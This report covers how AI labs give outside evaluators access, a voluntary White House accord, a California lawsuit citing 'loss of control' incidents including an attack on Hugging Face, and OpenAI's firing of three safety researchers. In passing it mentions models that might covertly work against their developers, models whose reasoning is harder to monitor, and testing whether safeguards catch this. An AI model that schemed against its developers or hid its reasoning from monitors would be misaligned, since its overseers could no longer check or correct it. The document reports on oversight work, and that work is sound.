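On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does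 not specify how the evaluations should work.

The law goes further than the accord in some respects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk, but as passed it did not require an audit. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general cited 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, as evidence of a "loss of control". Lawyers in such a case may obtain documents that no evaluator would see, though probably too late to affect a launch.

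Two people familiar with the negotiations over the promised evaluations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

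METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. New evaluators therefore start with the least freedom, and Anthropic decides whether to promote them. Testing whether new evaluators can keep information confidential is reasonable, but the arrangement also gives them a reason to please Anthropic.

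Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison describes the researchers' access well but their authority poorly, because a bank does not choose its examiners or decide how long they stay, and the regulator that employs them can punish the bank.

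OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares them with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices | No access to architecture, customer data or privileged information |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
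| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it speaks to and can withhold some information |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Examine the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
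| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse the insides of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme is useful but falls short of Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the pilots are short, the assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism of the access terms rests largely on what OpenAI and the assessors published.

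OpenAI calls this a first phase and says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, under procedures that balance deep access with security and confidentiality. Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

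Critics need enough time to use their access, because a small team may be unable to find what matters even when a company hands over everything. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than that of human researchers.

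As reported, none of these agreements requires the company to respond to the findings. McCandlish voluntarily responded at length to METR's November report and promised an analysis by Anthropic.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

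OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the background. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face inquiry, as the suspected leaker. They asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to him. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

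The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and all three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, also denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", in posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

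Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, perhaps for legal reasons, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of earlier disputes between OpenAI and its staff. But a company's record is weak evidence about a particular dismissal.

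The dispute is harder to resolve because it involves model architecture, the information OpenAI most wanted to protect. The researchers had been warning colleagues about designs that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An employee who explains such a danger to an evaluator may have to come close to describing the secret design. Without clear rules, a cautious employee will say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties.

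In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Under the terms it later gave Apollo, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, so an employee who isn't chosen cannot raise a concern with Apollo through approved channels.
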